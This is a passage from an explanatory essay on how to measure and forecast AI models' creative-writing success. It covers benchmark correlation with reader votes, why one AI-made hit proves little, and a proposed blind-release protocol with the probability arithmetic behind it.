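At a correlation of 0.07 the measure removes about 0.2% of the error, at 0.3 about 5%, and at 0.8 about 40%. A steady curve with little noise doesn't help if the correlation is low. For example, a developer might find that larger models write longer stories, with length increasing along an almost perfect line. The developer could then predict the length of the next model's stories, but not whether readers will finish them.

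The correlations in the table compare individual stories, but a forecaster mostly wants to compare models. A measure could be useless for choosing between two stories by one model and still rank models correctly, because averaging over many stories removes much of the noise. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 26 open models by comparing rankings from 15 benchmarks with the creative-writing ranking of LM Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one.

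Benchmark rankings agreed better with the votes when the researchers used only the more unusual prompts. In one comparison, the rank correlations with the votes were only 0.15 and 0.09 for the two groups of least unusual prompts. At 0.15, a benchmark puts two models in the same order as the voters about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues also note that whether models appear to improve depends on the measure. Larger models do better in studies that measure novelty against web text, but scores decline in studies that measure how much a model's answers differ from one another.

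Readers' votes are a better target for a forecast than any of the automatic measures. A developer could predict that a planned model will win 60% of blind votes against a named current model, then collect the votes and compare. A similar forecast about a panel of experts could be checked the same way. An automatic score that has tracked the votes across many models would be a reasonable input to the forecast. Those models would have to include new ones, though, because training a model to raise the score can break the link between the score and what readers want.

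### What one commercial success would prove

A song or book made with AI that sold widely would answer a survey question about the first AI best-seller without any of these scores. Judging the model's ability from that success would require facts that sales figures don't contain.

When a model's song or novel succeeds, a person may have written the lyrics, rewritten chapters, or picked one draft from 500. The success is then partly theirs, and a larger model might need just as much help. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person helped, as with the regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize whose authorship is still in doubt.

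The size of the market also matters, since a weekly chart that counts only paid downloads in one genre can be much easier to enter than a chart of everything people listen to. Advertising, a place on a popular playlist, or news reports about the novelty of a machine-made hit can also bring in an audience, though such reports would probably not help the hundredth AI-made song.

The number of failures is the most important missing figure. If developers and hobbyists release 100,000 AI-made songs in a year and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success, about ten will be hits, and journalists will write about those ten. A model that produced them would be no better at writing hits than an ordinary musician whose songs had the same chance of success. It would only have released more songs. To estimate a success rate, researchers need a complete list of releases before the results are in.

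### A version of Joubert's question with an answer

Joubert's wording leaves open what counts as a runaway hit, how many stories the model may publish, and how long "indefinitely" lasts. A forecaster could turn it into a test by fixing each of these before the first story appears:

| Part of the question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Attempts | one story a year, which the model chooses and nobody edits |
| Blind release | a new pen name each year, on a large reading website that tells its users some stories are machine-written but not which |
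| Promotion | the same starting position on the site as any other new story, and no paid advertising |
| Hit | enough completed reads in 90 days to have ranked in the top 0.01% of the previous year's stories |
| Comparison | new stories by experienced human authors, also under new pen names |
| Repetition | ten years, with access to new data each year |

The limit on attempts is necessary because a writer can succeed by luck given enough tries. If each story has a one in 10,000 chance of being a hit, the chance of at least one hit is about 1% with 100 stories, 10% with 1,000, and 63% with 10,000. A writer who produces one story a year is very unlikely to have a hit by luck alone.

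Repetition is the hardest part. If the chance of success each year is p and the years are independent, the chance of succeeding in all of n years is

$$p^n, \qquad \text{for example } 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The arithmetic is the same as for an exact match on ten tokens, with years in place of tokens. A model that succeeds 90% of the time each year has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten years in a row and a 12% chance of succeeding twenty. To have a 90% chance of ten in a row, it would need to succeed almost 99% of the time each year. If the yearly chance of success is below 100%, the chance of never failing falls towards zero as the years go on, so nothing could satisfy "indefinitely and without failure" if the audience's choices involve any luck.

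A more useful standard would allow one miss in ten years. A model with a true hit rate of 90% would then pass 74% of the time, compared with 15% for a model with a rate of 70% and about 1% for a model with a rate of 50%. This distinguishes excellent models from moderate ones fairly well, though about one in four excellent models would fail.

Ten years is too long to wait for a result about a model that will be obsolete in two. Researchers could get evidence sooner by borrowing the design of Salganik and colleagues. They could recruit ten separate audiences of 700 people, about 7,000 in total, and give each audience the same 48 new stories, one of them by the model. Readers would see how many people in their own audience had finished each story. If the 48 stories were equally good, each would rank first in about 2% of audiences, so a model whose story ranked first in eight of the ten would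 have done far better than chance. Repeating the experiment with stories by admired human authors would help to estimate how often even a very good story ranks first.

The ten audiences would share one public mood, so the experiment would measure a story's success at only one moment. To test whether the model can follow changes in mood, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a new story every month or so. Being the best of 48 stories is also a much smaller success than being a runaway hit. Researchers would probably need more or shorter sessions than the music site did, because a story takes longer to read than a song takes to play.

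The design would also need many readers to detect early signs in weak models. Reliably detecting a rise from winning 2% of audiences to winning 4% would take roughly 1,100 audiences before the change and as many after it, or about 1.5 million readers in total. Researchers could use fewer by measuring the model's average share of completed reads instead of counting wins, since every audience would then provide some information. As with partial credit in arithmetic, they would still have to show that the smoother measure predicts wins.
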